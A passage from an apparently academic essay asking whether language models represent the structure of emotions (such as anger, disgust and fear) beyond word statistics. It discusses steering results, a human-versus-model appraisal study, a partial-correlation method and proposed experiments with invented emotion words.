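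The classifier could label each sentence as neutral or as one of six emotions, so this experiment could show whether steering for anger sometimes produces disgust. Wu and colleagues report that scores for the other emotions generally fell as steering got stronger. This is evidence against widespread spillover, but steering for one emotion could still have raised the score of a neighbouring one without changing the general trend.

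### Sharper boundaries than people have

Models and people may agree on which emotions are similar but differ in how clearly they separate them. *Too Categorical to be Human* compares people with eight language models on 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, written with some help from GPT-4o. Both were asked to imagine being in each scenario, with the emotion named, and to answer Smith and Ellsworth's 17 appraisal questions. The answers are the coordinates of a point for each scenario, so each emotion is represented by a cloud of points.

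The clouds have a broadly similar overall structure in people and models, but the models' clouds are tighter and farther apart. A classifier that predicted the emotion from the 17 appraisal answers got an F1 score of 0.26 for people and 0.63 to 0.80 for the models. To tell any two emotions apart, it relied on the equivalent of about nine appraisals for people and three or four for the models.

When asked which appraisals distinguish two emotions, the models were also more consistent with their own ratings than people were with theirs. The models' answers correlated moderately with the differences in their ratings, at up to 0.55, while the correlation for people was 0.06.

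Some of this contrast could come from noise, since random variation spreads out a cloud of points. After exclusions, the study had 41 participants and fewer than four ratings per scenario, and people who saw the same scenario agreed only modestly. But the paper includes checks for sampling noise, and differences between people were fairly consistent from one half of their answers to the other, so much of the variation is probably real.

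The study compares answers rather than activations and doesn't show which emotions are close to each other, but it does show a limit of comparisons with average human ratings. When the researchers split the participants into two random groups, the two groups' average answers for each emotion correlated at 0.91, even though individuals varied a great deal. A model can match such averages closely and still represent only typical anger, whereas people also recognise cold anger, helpless anger and anger at themselves. The distances calculated above have the same limit because they treat each emotion as one point.

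### Whether language explains the agreement

A more basic problem with using human data to decide between affect and word statistics is that most of the data are about words. Russell and Mehrabian's participants rated emotion terms, Shaver's sorted words, and the large lexicons consist of ratings of single words. People learn what "disgust" means partly from how others use it, and language models learn from the same kind of use. If ratings and activations both come from language, they will agree whether or not a model represents anything about affect.

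The coordinates from the semantic space place anger, disgust, fear and sadness on all three affective dimensions, and after the correction for valence they also reproduce the split into two pairs. Averaged static embeddings also match human valence ratings moderately well. So a match between a model's layers and human ratings doesn't require much processing in those layers.

One reply is that the objection relies on a false choice between word statistics and affect. People choose their words partly by how they feel, so a model that learns word use also learns some of the structure of affect. On this view, word statistics explain how the model acquired the arrangement, which may still be organized by affect.

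Word statistics seem to contain affective structure. If they do, almost any system trained on text should group anger with disgust, even one with no layers, which weakens any claim based on finding that grouping in a network's early layers. The more interesting question is whether the layers represent anything about affect that word use alone doesn't provide.

One way to find out is to compare three tables of similarities between emotions: one from the model (M), one from static embeddings (W) and one from people (H). The partial correlation measures how well the model matches people once the embeddings are taken into account:

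r(M,H given W) = (r(M,H) − r(M,W) · r(H,W)) / √((1 − r(M,W)²)(1 − r(H,W)²))

Suppose the model's table correlates with the embeddings at 0.9, and the human table correlates with them at 0.5. The embeddings alone would then account for a correlation of 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) between the model and people, leaving a partial correlation of zero. If the model matched people at 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.40, and the layers would have added something beyond the embeddings.

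The human table should come from something other than words, such as how similar people's bodily reactions are, or how similar they find the feelings that silent film clips give them. A clearly positive value would then show that the model has affective structure beyond its word embeddings, but a value of zero would still leave open whether the embeddings had already captured the affective structure.

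Comparisons across languages could also help, but results so far are mixed. Reichman and colleagues find much the same directions for emotions in five languages, which fits a structure that people share. Wu and colleagues compare two languages and find that a model trained on ratings from one predicts the other's ratings less well than its own. This could reflect differences in word use, or in how speakers feel about the things the words describe. The informative cases would be emotions whose names have close neighbours in one language but not in the other, while speakers of both report similar feelings.

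The sharp boundaries between emotions in *Too Categorical to be Human* give some support to the view that models learn how people write about emotions. Texts tend to describe typical cases, and the paper suggests that descriptions of an emotion converge on them. In one family of models with checkpoints from different stages of training, answers for the same emotion already varied less than people's after the first stage, when a model only learns to predict text. The distances between emotions grew mainly in the next stage, which used texts rich in reasoning.

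The clearest separation would come from cases where word use provides no information. One could define an invented emotion word in the prompt, for example as what people feel when a danger is near and they can do nothing about it, and track its representation through the layers. The word has never been used before, so its static embedding can't place it near any emotion. If its representation ends up near that of fear, the model has computed the position from the definition. Ordinary words in the definition, such as "danger", could partly explain this position, so the averaged embeddings of the whole prompt would be needed as a baseline.

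A similar test could target the pairs themselves. It could compare two versions of a story about a tenant who is furious with a landlord, changing one detail near the beginning so that the tenant either can or can't take the landlord to court. Almost all the words would stay the same, but the tenant would have control in only one version. If the model's arrangement depends on control, the representation of the helpless tenant should move away from disgust and towards sadness and fear. If it depends on the vocabulary of anger, neither version's representation should move. Measuring this at every layer would also show how early any shift begins.
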